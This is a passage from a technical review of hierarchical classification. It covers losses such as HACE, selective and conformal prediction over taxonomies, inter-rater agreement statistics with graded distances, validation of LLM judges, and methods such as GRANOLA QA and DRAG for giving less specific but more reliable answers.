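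Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano (2026) introduced hierarchy-aware cross-entropy (HACE) in *When Labels Have Structure*. The network has an output for every node, and HACE adds the probabilities upwards so that "France" is always at least as probable as "Paris". It also spreads the target from the correct leaf to its ancestors. With a setting of 0.5, "Paris" keeps half the weight, "France" gets a quarter and "Europe" gets the rest. Chan and colleagues warn that spreading the target without adding up the probabilities would make a category compete with its own subcategory, as happens with "Paris" and "France" in semantic entropy.

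HACE was more accurate than cross-entropy in 15 of the 18 combinations of six network designs and three datasets (everyday objects, aircraft and birds). The average gain was 4.66 per cent. HACE also did best on all three datasets when only a final layer was trained on top of a large pretrained network.

Chan and colleagues present HACE as different in kind from HXE because it changes the target as well as the prediction. But if all leaves are at the same depth, the two have the same form. In the four-city tree, the HACE loss for Paris is −0.5 ln p(Paris) − 0.25 ln p(France), since p(Europe) is 1 and adds nothing. Writing p(Paris) as p(France) × p(Paris | France) turns this into

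−0.5 ln p(Paris | France) − 0.75 ln p(France),

which is HXE with weights of 0.5 and 0.75. The true probabilities therefore minimise HACE too. Its weights are much less steep than those in Bertinetto and colleagues' stronger settings, which may be why it improved accuracy instead of reducing it.

The equivalence fails if the leaves are at different depths, as they are in the bird dataset. Suppose a branching separates a single species from a group of species, and each side has a true probability of one half. With the same setting of 0.5, the loss is lowest when the network assigns 0.4 to the species and 0.6 to the group. An optional step that spreads some of the target evenly over all leaves distorts the probabilities further. Chan and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, so the practical effect of these distortions is unknown.

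### Answering with a broader category

Neither these losses nor Karthik and colleagues' rule lets the classifier answer "France". In *To Each Metric Its Decoding*, Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025) allow any node as an answer and work out which is best under different ways of scoring errors. If error is measured by the number of steps through the tree from the answer to the truth, the best answer is the deepest node with more than half of the probability. In the four-city example that is France, whose expected distance is 1.8 steps, compared with 2.0 for Europe, 2.1 for Paris and 2.4 for Rome. Adding a penalty of c for each level of depth raises the required probability from one half to (1 + c)/2. Plaud and colleagues found that the choice of rule matters more as the input becomes more ambiguous, for example when they blur an image.

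Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, let the user set the required probability. Ordinary selective classification either gives the most specific label or gives none, which wastes information when a scan leaves the type of tumour in doubt but not that it is malignant. Their climbing rule has three steps:

1. Apply temperature scaling to the leaf probabilities and add them up through the tree.
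2. Start at the most probable leaf.
3. Move to the parent until the node's probability reaches the threshold.

In one example, a network's most probable label for an image was "golden retriever", with a probability of 0.29. The label was wrong, but with a threshold above 0.29 the rule returned a broader category that was correct.

A rule that climbs to the root is never wrong, so one also has to measure how informative the answers are. Goren and colleagues define the coverage of a node as

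coverage = 1 − ln(leaves under the node) / ln(all leaves).

A leaf scores 1 and the root scores 0. In a tree of 1,000 leaves, a node with 10 leaves under it scores 0.67 and one with 100 scores 0.33. The score therefore depends on how finely the taxonomy divides each subject. If 100 of the leaves are dog breeds and 10 are cat breeds, "cat" scores twice as much as "dog", although most people would find the two answers equally informative.

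Raising the threshold improves accuracy but reduces coverage. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, one large network got 13 per cent of answers wrong when every answer was a leaf. With a threshold of 0.77, errors fell to 4 per cent and average coverage was 0.8.

With Climbing, raising the threshold never turns a right answer into a wrong one, which may matter to users. An older rule, Max-Coverage, chooses the most informative node that reaches the threshold, wherever it is in the tree. In the four-city example, it answers "Rome" at a threshold of 0.3 and "France" at 0.5, so if the truth is Rome, raising the threshold makes the answer wrong. At 0.5, Climbing moves up from Rome past Italy, which has a probability of 0.4, to Europe. This avoids the error but loses the useful answer "France", which has a probability of 0.6.

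Goren and colleagues tested the rules on 1,115 ImageNet classifiers and measured the area under the curve of errors against coverage, where lower is better. In their main comparison, where only climbing used temperature scaling, climbing reduced the area by 14.9 per cent relative to selective classification without a tree, and Max-Coverage reduced it by 6.9 per cent. When every rule used temperature scaling, the reductions were 12.5 per cent for climbing and 11.1 per cent for Max-Coverage, so most of climbing's lead came from better leaf probabilities. Training made a bigger difference than the choice between the two rules. Versions of CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions, had a median area about 38 per cent smaller than networks of the same design without that training.

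### Setting the threshold for a target accuracy

Users usually know what accuracy they want but not which threshold would achieve it. Goren and colleagues' algorithm finds the threshold from a set of labelled images that the network hasn't trained on. For each image, it finds the lowest threshold at which climbing gives a correct answer. It then sorts these thresholds and, for a target of 95 per cent, picks the one that is high enough for about 95 per cent of the images.

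The resulting accuracy will be within a margin ε of the target with a chosen probability. This guarantee assumes that the labelled and future images are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with random draws from one source. With 5,000 labelled images, a target of 95 per cent and a probability of 90 per cent, ε is about half a percentage point.

The table compares the algorithm with DARTS, a 2012 method also designed to give the most specific answers for a given accuracy. Errors are in percentage points, averaged over the 1,115 classifiers, with 1,000 random sets of labelled images per classifier.

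| Target accuracy | Error, DARTS | Error, Goren and colleagues | Coverage, DARTS | Coverage, Goren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14.52 | 10.79 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 95% | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

The errors of 0.02 presumably measure how far the average accuracy over many sets of images was from the target. They can't be the typical error for a single set, because with 5,000 images chance alone moves the accuracy by about 0.3 points at a target of 95 per cent. The large error at a target of 70 per cent is harmless, because most of the classifiers are already more accurate than that when they answer only with leaves, and no threshold can make them less accurate. The proof excludes this case by assuming that no two images need the same threshold, but every image that the network classifies correctly at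 the leaf needs a threshold of zero.

### Conformal prediction

The sorting step comes from conformal prediction, a method for turning a classifier's output into a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It works with any classifier, whether or not its probabilities are accurate. The common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

1. Set aside n labelled examples that the classifier hasn't trained on.
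2. Give each example a score for how badly the right label fits, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to that label.
3. Sort the scores. To include the right label at least 1 − α of the time, take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. For a new case, return every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the classifier assigned probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to the right labels for nine examples, and the target is 80 per cent. The cut-off is the eighth-lowest score, which is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the method returns every label with a probability of at least 0.3. For the four-city example, it returns Rome and Paris.

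The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new case is exchangeable with the nine examples, its score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. It is therefore among the lowest eight at least 80 per cent of the time, and whenever it is, the set contains the right label.

A poor classifier makes the sets larger but doesn't break the guarantee. The guarantee holds only on average over all cases, so a method with a target of 90 per cent could include the right label 99 per cent of the time for common species and half the time for rare ones. The method also relies on a fixed list of labels, so conformal methods for free text have to work differently.

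### Limiting how many categories a set may use

The set of Rome and Paris doesn't correspond to any single node of the tree, so a system that must answer with one node would have to return "Europe". In *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity*, Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) let the user limit a set's representation complexity, which is the smallest number of nodes that together contain exactly its leaves. Paris and Lyon have a complexity of one, since "France" covers both, while Rome and Paris have a complexity of two.

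One example is a photograph of the wild flower *Lotus corniculatus* from PlantCLEF 2015, a collection of 1,000 European plant species. If the answer must be a single node in the taxonomy, it is the root, which covers all 1,000 species. If it can have up to three nodes, the answer is *Lotus corniculatus*, *Tulipa sylvestris* and *Ficaria verna*. These three species look alike but belong to distant branches of the botanical tree, so no small category contains them all.

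When the answer must be a single node, Mortier and colleagues climb the taxonomy from the most probable leaf, as Goren and colleagues do. When the answer can combine up to r nodes, they add leaves one at a time, starting with the most probable. After each addition, they find the smallest set that contains all the leaves added so far and can be formed from at most r nodes. They stop when the probability of that set reaches a cut-off chosen using labelled examples.

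Both algorithms use randomness because moving up a tree adds probability in large jumps. One step might raise the total from 0.6 to 0.99 when the target is 0.9, and always taking that step would make the sets needlessly large. The algorithms sometimes return the smaller set instead, just often enough to hit the target on average. Without this randomization, the single-node answers for PlantCLEF contained an average of 999 of the 1,000 species.

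The next table shows the average number of leaves in sets that contained the correct leaf 90 per cent of the time. The two columns without a limit on nodes use different conformal methods. One scores labels as Mortier and colleagues do, and the other is designed to make the sets as small as possible.

| Dataset | Classes | One node | Up to three nodes | No limit, same scoring | No limit, smallest sets |
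|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 10 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| DBpedia (text) | 219 | 26.6 | 17.7 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| Caltech-256 (images) | 256 | 44.7 | 20.3 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| PlantCLEF 2015 (images) | 1,000 | 521 | 390 | 44 | 25.5 |

An average below one means that some sets were empty. Allowing up to three nodes helped on every dataset, but the *Lotus corniculatus* photograph is far from typical. On PlantCLEF, where the classifier's first choice was right only 42 per cent of the time, sets of up to three nodes still contained 390 species on average. The smallest sets averaged 25.5 species but took about 24 nodes to describe, so they were little more than lists of unrelated plants. Mortier and colleagues partly blame the tree, which has only three levels (family, genus and species). A botanical tree also groups plants by descent rather than by appearance, which is all a photograph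 shows. Bertinetto and colleagues saw a related effect when they shuffled the classes in their tree. Networks trained on the shuffled tree made much more severe mistakes.

### Categories with several parents

In many taxonomies, a category can have more than one parent. Viral pneumonia is both a lung disease and a viral infection, so those two answers overlap. Adding up the leaves under a node still gives its probability, but siblings no longer exclude one another. If a patient has viral pneumonia with probability 0.5, asthma with 0.3 and measles with 0.2, then "lung disease" has 0.8 and "viral infection" has 0.7, which add up to 1.5.

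den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*, developed a method, HCC, that allows several parents. It looks for the set of nodes with the lowest cost,

cost = number of nodes + β × number of leaves they contain,

where a small β favours short answers and a large β favours specific ones. HCC considers different ways to cut through the tree. Each cut is a collection of nodes that together contain every leaf, with no node above another. The four-city tree has five cuts, including the four cities, the two countries and Europe alone. From each cut, HCC keeps the nodes whose probability reaches the conformal cut-off, and it returns the cheapest result. If a right label has several parents in the same cut, including one of them is enough.

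The earlier cut-off of 0.3 selects Rome and Paris from the cities, at a cost of 2 + 2β. The single node "Europe" has a cost of 1 + 4β. HCC therefore returns "Europe" if β is below 0.5 and "Rome or Paris" if β is above 0.5.

Choosing the set with the lowest penalty from several could break the guarantee, because each set may miss the right label in different cases. HCC prevents this by scoring each labelled example by its worst fit in any of the cuts. A node is at least as probable as any leaf under it, so the worst fit always comes from the cut made of leaves. The correction therefore leaves the cut-off the same as in ordinary conformal prediction.

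The number of cuts grows extremely fast with the depth of the tree. For ImageNet, whose tree has 1,860 nodes and 17 levels, den Hengst and colleagues considered only one cut per level. This restriction keeps the guarantee but may miss the optimal set.

| Dataset and target | Ordinary conformal prediction | HCC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 98% | 11.0 labels | 3.7 nodes containing 86 leaves |
| DBpedia, 99.97% | 2.7 labels | 1.2 nodes containing 4.1 leaves |
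| Music genres, 90% | 3.3 labels | 1.3 nodes containing 4.6 leaves |

HCC's answers are shorter but vaguer than ordinary sets, especially on ImageNet, where they cover almost eight times as many classes. Replacing each ordinary set with the lowest category that contains all its classes would give even vaguer answers, covering 345 classes on average.

Den Hengst and colleagues tested which kind of answer people prefer by voting themselves on 500 random samples from DBpedia and ImageNet. Among the votes that expressed a preference, 57 per cent favoured HCC on DBpedia and 71 per cent on ImageNet. The evidence is weak because they had designed the method and could tell which answers came from it. Their significance test also treated several votes on the same sample as independent.

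A broader category helps in some cases but not others. For a picture of a whiptail, all the judges preferred "lizard" to a list of lizard species. When HCC replaced a list of several dozen household objects with the word "whole", none of them had a preference. For a picture of a ram, they all preferred "ram or bighorn" to "bovid".

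## Agreement statistics for overlapping labels

When one person labels a picture "whiptail" and another labels it "lizard", both may be right, but a simple count of matching labels treats them as disagreeing. Entropy has the same problem with "Paris" and "France". Agreement statistics differ from entropy in two ways. They compare raters, human or machine, over many items instead of measuring the spread of answers to one question, and they correct for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Some of them also allow for partial agreement, through a distance function that specifies how far apart any two labels are. (Worked examples without a named source are this reference's own arithmetic.)

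### Correcting for chance

The percentage of items on which two raters agree depends heavily on how common each label is. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of a dialogue in which 95 per cent of utterances are statements and 5 per cent are requests for information. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5 per cent of utterances, so an observed agreement of 90 per cent would be slightly worse than chance.

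Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this by comparing two averages:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ.

The observed disagreement, Dₒ, is the average distance between two labels that different raters gave to the same item. The expected disagreement, Dₑ, is the average distance between two labels drawn from the whole dataset, regardless of item. Alpha is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree as much as chance would predict, and negative if they agree less.

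*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which Meg and Owen each label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six, so observed disagreement is 0.4. Of their 20 labels, 14 are 0 and 6 are 1, so two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6/(20 × 19), or 0.44. Alpha is therefore only 0.095, although the raters agree on most items.

Weighted kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1968, has the same form as alpha but computes chance agreement by drawing one label from each rater's own distribution. Alpha instead pools the labels of all raters. Weighted kappa compares only two raters, while alpha can handle any number and allows missing labels.

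### The distance function

The simplest distance is 0 for identical labels and 1 for all others, which makes "Paris" as far from "France" as from "Lyon". Both statistics also accept graded distances. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, describes an R package that lets users supply their own distance function.

Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two raters label 100 utterances as statements, requests for information, or checks. Artstein and Poesio place checks halfway between the other two. The raters disagree on 12 utterances, and six of those disagreements involve a check. Counting each of these six as half a disagreement reduces observed disagreement from 0.12 to 0.09. Alpha rises only from 0.80 to 0.82, because the half weights also reduce expected disagreement, from 0.60 to 0.49.

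*Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (Passonneau, 2006) uses a distance called MASI for labels that are sets. The distance is 1 minus a similarity, which is the product of two numbers. The first is the size of the sets' intersection divided by the size of their union. The second is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other, and 0 if they have nothing in common.

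| Labels | Overlap | Factor for the relation | Similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} and {A} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {A} and {A, B} | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| {A, B} and {B, C} | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 8/9 |
| {A} and {B} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

MASI is one of the few measures that score nested and overlapping labels differently. It is less suitable for vague answers such as "France", because the similarity depends on how many places the set for "France" contains. If the set is Paris and Lyon, its similarity to "Paris" is 1/3. If it contains 100 towns, including Paris, the similarity is 0.007, almost the same as for contradictory answers. Passonneau applied MASI to summaries and to coreference, where annotators mark which expressions refer to the same thing. In those tasks, every member of the set belongs to the label, whereas "France" means only one of its towns is the birthplace.

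### Why a more lenient distance can lower alpha

Suppose two raters look up the birthplaces of ten composers.

| Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Relation | Composers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | Exact | 3 |
| France | France | Exact | 3 |
| Lyon | Lyon | Exact | 1 |
| Paris | France | Nested | 2 |
| Paris | Lyon | Disjoint | 1 |

Of the 20 labels, nine are "Paris", eight are "France" and three are "Lyon". The next table shows alpha for four ways of counting a nested pair. The value of 2/3 is the MASI distance between "France" and either city if "France" stands for the set of Paris and Lyon.

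| Distance between nested labels | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all or nothing) | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 2/3 (MASI) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

Treating nested pairs more leniently lowers alpha, even though two of the three disagreements are nested. "France" is so common here that two labels drawn at random are often nested too. A nested pair is therefore weak evidence that the raters were looking at the same composer.

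Counting nested pairs as half a disagreement raises alpha only if they make up a larger share of the observed disagreements than of the expected ones. Here they make up 67 per cent of the observed disagreements and 78 per cent of the expected ones, so alpha does not rise. If the raters had given "Paris" and "France" for the last composer instead of "Paris" and "Lyon", all three observed disagreements would be nested, as would 85 per cent of the expected ones. Counting nested pairs as half would then raise alpha from 0.51 to 0.58.

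Setting the distance between nested labels to zero also breaks the triangle inequality, a usual mathematical rule for distances under which the path between two labels can't be made shorter by going through a third. "Paris" and "Lyon" are 1 apart, so if both are equally far from "France", the rule requires that distance to be at least one half. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, assume this rule but leave open whether it is needed. According to Artstein and Poesio, alpha requires only that identical labels have a distance of zero, so a user may break the rule.

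### Raters who use different levels of detail

Graded distances work poorly if one rater is consistently vaguer than the other. Suppose one rater answers "Paris" for five composers and "Rome" for five others, and a second rater answers "France" for the first five and "Italy" for the rest. They never contradict each other, but alpha is −0.27 with the all-or-nothing distance. Counting each nested pair as half a disagreement raises alpha to 0.24, which is still usually considered poor. Replacing each city with its country raises it to 1.

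Converting the labels to the level the user needs works better here, since the raters differ in how much detail they gave, not in what they believe. In another article, Krippendorff lists among alpha's uses measuring how much reliability is gained or lost by merging categories, and measuring the reliability of decisions within a conceptual hierarchy. Reporting alpha for cities and again for countries would show at which level the raters disagree. The all-or-nothing distance is then adequate at each level if both raters gave enough detail for it.

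### The same idea for a single question

The average distance between two labels can also measure a model's uncertainty about one question. The statistician C. R. Rao proposed it in 1982 as a measure of diversity, now known as Rao's quadratic entropy:

Q = Σ p(a) p(b) d(a, b),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of answers, p is the probability of each answer and d is the distance between them. Despite the name, there is no logarithm.

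In the birthplace example (Paris four times, France three, Lyon twice, Europe once), two answers drawn at random differ with probability 1 − (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.70, so Q is 0.70 if every difference counts fully. Only "Paris" and "Lyon" contradict each other, and the probability of drawing one of each is 2 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.16. The other 0.54 comes from nested pairs. If nested pairs count as half a difference, Q is 0.16 + 0.27 = 0.43, and if they don't count at all, Q is 0.16.

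| Sample | Nested pairs count fully | Half | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris 4, France 3, Île-de-France 2, Europe 1 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Paris 4, France 3, Lyon 2, Europe 1 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Paris 4, Marseille 3, Lyon 2, Lille 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1958 9, 22 March 1958 1 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1958 8, 22 March 1958 1, 19 May 1958 1 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The last column gives the chance that two random answers contradict each other, so it is easy to interpret. It separates the three birthplace samples, which semantic entropy cannot do, and it stays low for the last sample, unlike logical graph uncertainty. But both scores can be low when the model doesn't know the answer and responds vaguely. Counting nested pairs as half a contradiction reduces this problem but doesn't solve it, since ten answers of "1958" still score zero.

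Kernel language entropy also starts from a table of pairwise similarities, but it requires eigenvalues, while Q requires only an average. On an ordered scale, if d is the number of grades between two answers, Q is twice the threshold variance.

Alpha's expected disagreement is Q for the pooled labels, with a small correction because alpha excludes comparisons of a label with itself. Its observed disagreement is Q averaged over items, with a similar correction. One can therefore compute alpha for a model by treating its repeated samples as raters. The result shows whether answers to the same question are closer together than answers to different questions.

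The correction for chance matters most when many questions share a few possible answers. On yes-or-no questions, Q can't exceed 0.5, so a value of 0.4 indicates more doubt than it would on questions about birthplaces. But if every question has its own set of answers, two answers to different questions almost never match. Expected disagreement is then close to 1, and alpha is about 1 minus the average Q.

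### When a rater finds several labels reasonable

So far each rater has given one answer per item, but raters sometimes find more than one defensible, for instance because a comment is toxic under one reading of the instructions but not another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy and studies how it affects which language model developers choose as a judge. Developers usually choose the judge that agrees best with human ratings, and those ratings usually come from forced choice, where each rater must pick one option. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply.

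Forcing raters to choose one label hides which other labels they consider reasonable. If half the raters are sure that a comment is toxic and half are sure that it isn't, their choices split evenly. The choices also split evenly if every rater finds both answers reasonable and picks one at random. But half the raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label in the first case and all of them do in the second, so a moderator who wants to remove anything that most people could reasonably call toxic would remove only the second comment. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets (the options each rater considers reasonable) only if the instructions tell raters what to do when several options fit, such as by adding a "maybe" option for those cases.

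Their experiments used 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They asked each model for forced choices and response sets, with ten samples per item, and compared ways of choosing a judge:

- Categorical measures, including Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, compared the most common forced choices.
- Distributional measures compared how often people and the judge chose each option.
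- Their own measure compared the share of response sets that contained each option, using the mean squared error.

Guerdan and colleagues then tested the chosen judges on two practical tasks, deciding which outputs to filter and estimating how many outputs had a given property. In the final version of the paper, which covers nine commercial models, they report that judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31 per cent worse than those chosen with response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced choice on the toxicity task. However, its filtering decisions were 30 per cent less consistent with people's than those of Mistral Small, which ranked first by response sets and seventh by forced choice.

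These experiments used simulated human response sets because the datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues assumed a probability that someone who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, and varied it over the range they had measured for the models. On one task, rating the fluency of summaries, the range was 0.1 to 0.53. They used the same probability for every item in a task, although some comments are surely more ambiguous than others. The 31 per cent is therefore the loss that could occur if people vary as much as models do in how they resolve doubtful cases, not the usual loss. When the assumed probability was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best distributional measure did almost as well as response sets, but the categorical measures already did worse.

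Forced choice may not need to be replaced altogether. A sample of 100 items with both forced-choice and response-set human ratings was enough to choose judges nearly as well as full response sets did, though this result also relies on simulated ratings. Another option is to apply alpha to response sets with the MASI distance, since comparing "toxic" with "toxic or not toxic" is equivalent to comparing {A} with {A, B}.

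### What one figure for a whole dataset hides

Because alpha averages over items, it doesn't show whether disagreement is spread across many items or concentrated in a few. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) divided three software engineering datasets by how closely the human raters agreed on each item. In a set of 400 descriptions of code changes, each rated by six people on a scale from 0 to 4, nearly half had ratings at least two points apart. Alpha for those items was only 0.24 to 0.40.

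Alpha values for such subsets need careful interpretation because the denominator, expected disagreement, changes too. In another of the datasets, three people rated summaries of code. Where exactly two of them gave the same rating, alpha was 0.54 for content adequacy but 0.13 for conciseness. Two of the three pairs of raters disagree on each of these summaries for either criterion, so the difference in alpha must come from how far apart the ratings were and how much they varied between summaries. If nearly every summary gets a high rating for conciseness, expected disagreement is small and alpha is low.

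He and colleagues also found that disagreement can make a model judge look better than people. Studies often compare the judge with the median human rating but compare people with one another, and the median is more stable than any one person's rating. To make the comparison fairer, He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the others. By this standard, the best judge from each original study did worse than people overall on all three datasets.

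Selecting items because certain raters disagree lowers those raters' measured agreement, but not that of a rater whose ratings weren't used in the selection. On the most disputed summaries, GPT-4-turbo still appeared to judge content better than people, but a held-out person showed the same apparent advantage when He and colleagues put that person in the judge's place. Newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) did not consistently improve on the original judges.

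### Choosing the distance without flattering the result

Graded distances let researchers choose whichever one gives the best figure, and the choice can matter a lot. Krippendorff computes alpha for one small dataset with four standard distances and gets 0.743, 0.797, 0.815 and 0.849. In the example with Paris and Rome, changing the distance raised alpha from below zero to 0.24. Artstein and Poesio warn that several distances between sets are justifiable and that each gives a different alpha for the same data, which makes the values hard to interpret. A fixed threshold, such as the commonly accepted 0.67, therefore means little unless the distance is fixed too.

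Braylan and colleagues looked for a way to use the data to choose a distance function. They found that the threshold for an acceptable alpha varies greatly with the task and the distance function. Their alternatives to alpha compare whole distributions of distances instead of averages. One estimates a lower bound on the share of same-item distances that are significantly smaller than chance. Another uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of within-item and between-item distances. In the example of the ten composers, the gap is 0.37 if nested pairs count as full or half disagreements, but only 0.04 if they count as no disagreement. This is a reason to avoid the most lenient distance for those data. However, the distances that best separate items on this statistic may not reflect how serious a mistake is for the user.

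A safer approach is to choose the distance before collecting labels and justify it by how people will use the labels. Passonneau likewise holds that how much agreement is needed depends on how the data will be used. Researchers can then report alpha for several distances, including all-or-nothing, along with the observed and expected disagreement for each. For the ten composers, those figures would show that alpha fell to 0.30 because expected disagreement shrank, not because the raters contradicted each other more often. Researchers also need to fix the level of detail in advance, since converting cities to countries raised alpha to 1 without changing the distance function.

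## Giving a less specific answer when the specific one is doubtful

A user can learn from an uncertainty score that "22 March 1958" is doubtful, but not what they can trust instead. In the birth date example (22 March 1958 four times, 19 May 1958 three times, 15 August 1958 twice, 3 June 1961 once), nine of the ten samples agree on the year, so a system could reply "1958". The user then gets an answer that is probably true, without having to interpret a probability.

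Without special instructions, models do little to signal doubt. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3 per cent of wrong answers carried no hedge, and that hedging separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. Models don't reliably give vaguer answers either. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) studied Pythia, a family of fairly small models that only continue text. A simple classifier could distinguish real names from invented ones using a model's internal activations, with an AUROC above 0.9 for models with more than two billion parameters. Yet the models usually gave invented people a specific birthplace, and the larger ones even assigned a higher probability to a wrong specific place than to a true generic phrase. However, some of the generic phrases, such as "his birthplace", were so uninformative that a careful speaker would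 avoid them too.

(Worked examples without a named source are this reference's own arithmetic.)

### GRANOLA QA: marking answers at several levels

Ordinary question-answering tests discourage vaguer answers, because "1958" counts as wrong if the reference answer is a full date. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, proposed a different way of marking called GRANOLA QA, short for "granularity of labels". In December 2023 they asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils was born, and its answers were the three 1958 dates in the birth date example. All three dates were wrong, but the year was right.

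In GRANOLA QA, each question has a list of reference answers ordered from fine to coarse. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?", the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. The marking produces two scores:

- Accuracy is 1 if the model's answer matches any reference answer, and 0 otherwise.
- Informativeness is exp(−λ(i − 1)), where i is the position of the most specific reference answer that matches. It is 0 if none matches.

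With λ = 0.5, "Westcliff-on-Sea" has an informativeness score of 1, "Essex" 0.61 and "England" 0.37. The score depends only on an answer's position in the list, not on how much it narrows down the possibilities. "A Taiwanese record label" also gets 0.61 if it is listed second, after the label's name.

To build the test set, Yona and colleagues took questions from the existing EntityQuestions collection and used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to find short descriptions of the people and places. They then had Google's PaLM 2-L model write coarser versions of each answer and told it to stop before the answers became trivial. The test set has 12,452 questions of 16 types, with an average of 2.9 reference answers each. Unlike the opening example, none of the 16 types has dates as answers.

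Yona and colleagues checked 358 reference answers to 124 questions by hand and found that all were factually correct. In 6 per cent of cases an answer was trivial, such as "a music label" for a question about which music label represents a singer. In 9 per cent a less specific answer was wrongly placed before a more specific one, such as "a public university" before "a public university in Utah".

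The matching is a weaker point because it relies on shared words instead of entailment. It accepted "London" as a match for "London Borough of Sutton", with a word-overlap score of 0.40. The wrong answer "London Borough of Camden" would score 0.75. But general measures of similarity in meaning would not help. One of them, BLEURT, gave an average of 0.28 to answers that were correct but less specific and 0.26 to wrong answers.

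### DRAG: answering with what the samples share

Yona and colleagues also proposed a way to produce coarser answers, Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG). It has two steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Have a language model replace them with the most specific answer that is consistent with all of them, or with "I don't know" if they have nothing meaningful in common.

For example, the instructions say that Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin should become "Germany". A majority vote would have chosen Hamburg.

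Yona and colleagues tested DRAG on PaLM 2-M and PaLM 2-L, two sizes of a model Google released in 2023. Their main reported gain, nearly 20 points in accuracy, is the difference between marking DRAG's answers against all the reference answers and marking the same answers against only the most specific one. For methods without aggregation, the difference was about 5 points. DRAG's gain over ordinary answering is smaller, as the PaLM 2-M results show. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other rows.

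| Result | Ordinary answering | DRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50% | about 36% |
| "I don't know" | – | 7% |
| Right, but coarser than the best reference | 5% | 20% |
| Right at the most specific level | about 45% | about 37% |

DRAG reduced errors by about 14 points, but it also made some answers vaguer when the specific version would have been right. Coarse answers rose by 15 points and specific ones fell by about 8. Average informativeness rises only if a coarse answer is worth more than about half as much as a specific one, and Yona and colleagues report that it did rise. Instructing the model to say "I don't know" when unsure reduced errors about as much, but left 20 per cent of questions unanswered.

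The largest gains came on questions about obscure people and things. Ordinary accuracy fell steeply as the subject's Wikipedia page views declined, while accuracy that counts correct answers at any level of detail stayed nearly flat. Yona and colleagues conclude that models have learned something about rare subjects, only in less detail. They acknowledge that coarse answers may instead be easier to guess. A model can guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name without any other information about the person. One could test this by asking about invented people with similar names and counting how often the model still names a country.

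DRAG's instructions are ambiguous when the samples are nested. An answer consistent with all the samples could be one that contradicts none of them or one that every sample entails. The table compares these two readings with a rule that picks the most specific answer entailed by at least 80 per cent of the samples.

| Sample | Contradicts none | Entailed by all | Entailed by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
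| Paris 4, France 3, Lyon 2, Europe 1 | France | Europe | France |
| Paris 4, France 3, Île-de-France 2, Europe 1 | Paris | Europe | France |
| 1958 9, 22 March 1958 1 | 22 March 1958 | 1958 | 1958 |
| The birth date example | Between 1958 and 1961 | Between 1958 and 1961 | 1958 |

Under the first reading, which is closest to DRAG's wording, a date the model gave once in ten tries becomes the answer. Under the second, one "Europe" among the samples makes the whole reply equally vague. Both readings also let a single stray sample spoil the result. If one answer in ten gives the wrong year, the chance that all samples fall in 1958 is 59 per cent with five samples and only 35 per cent with ten, so sampling more makes the reply vaguer. The third rule avoids these problems. It is the same as climbing a taxonomy until enough of the probability lies below the current node, and it leaves open how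 high the threshold should be.

### What newer models showed

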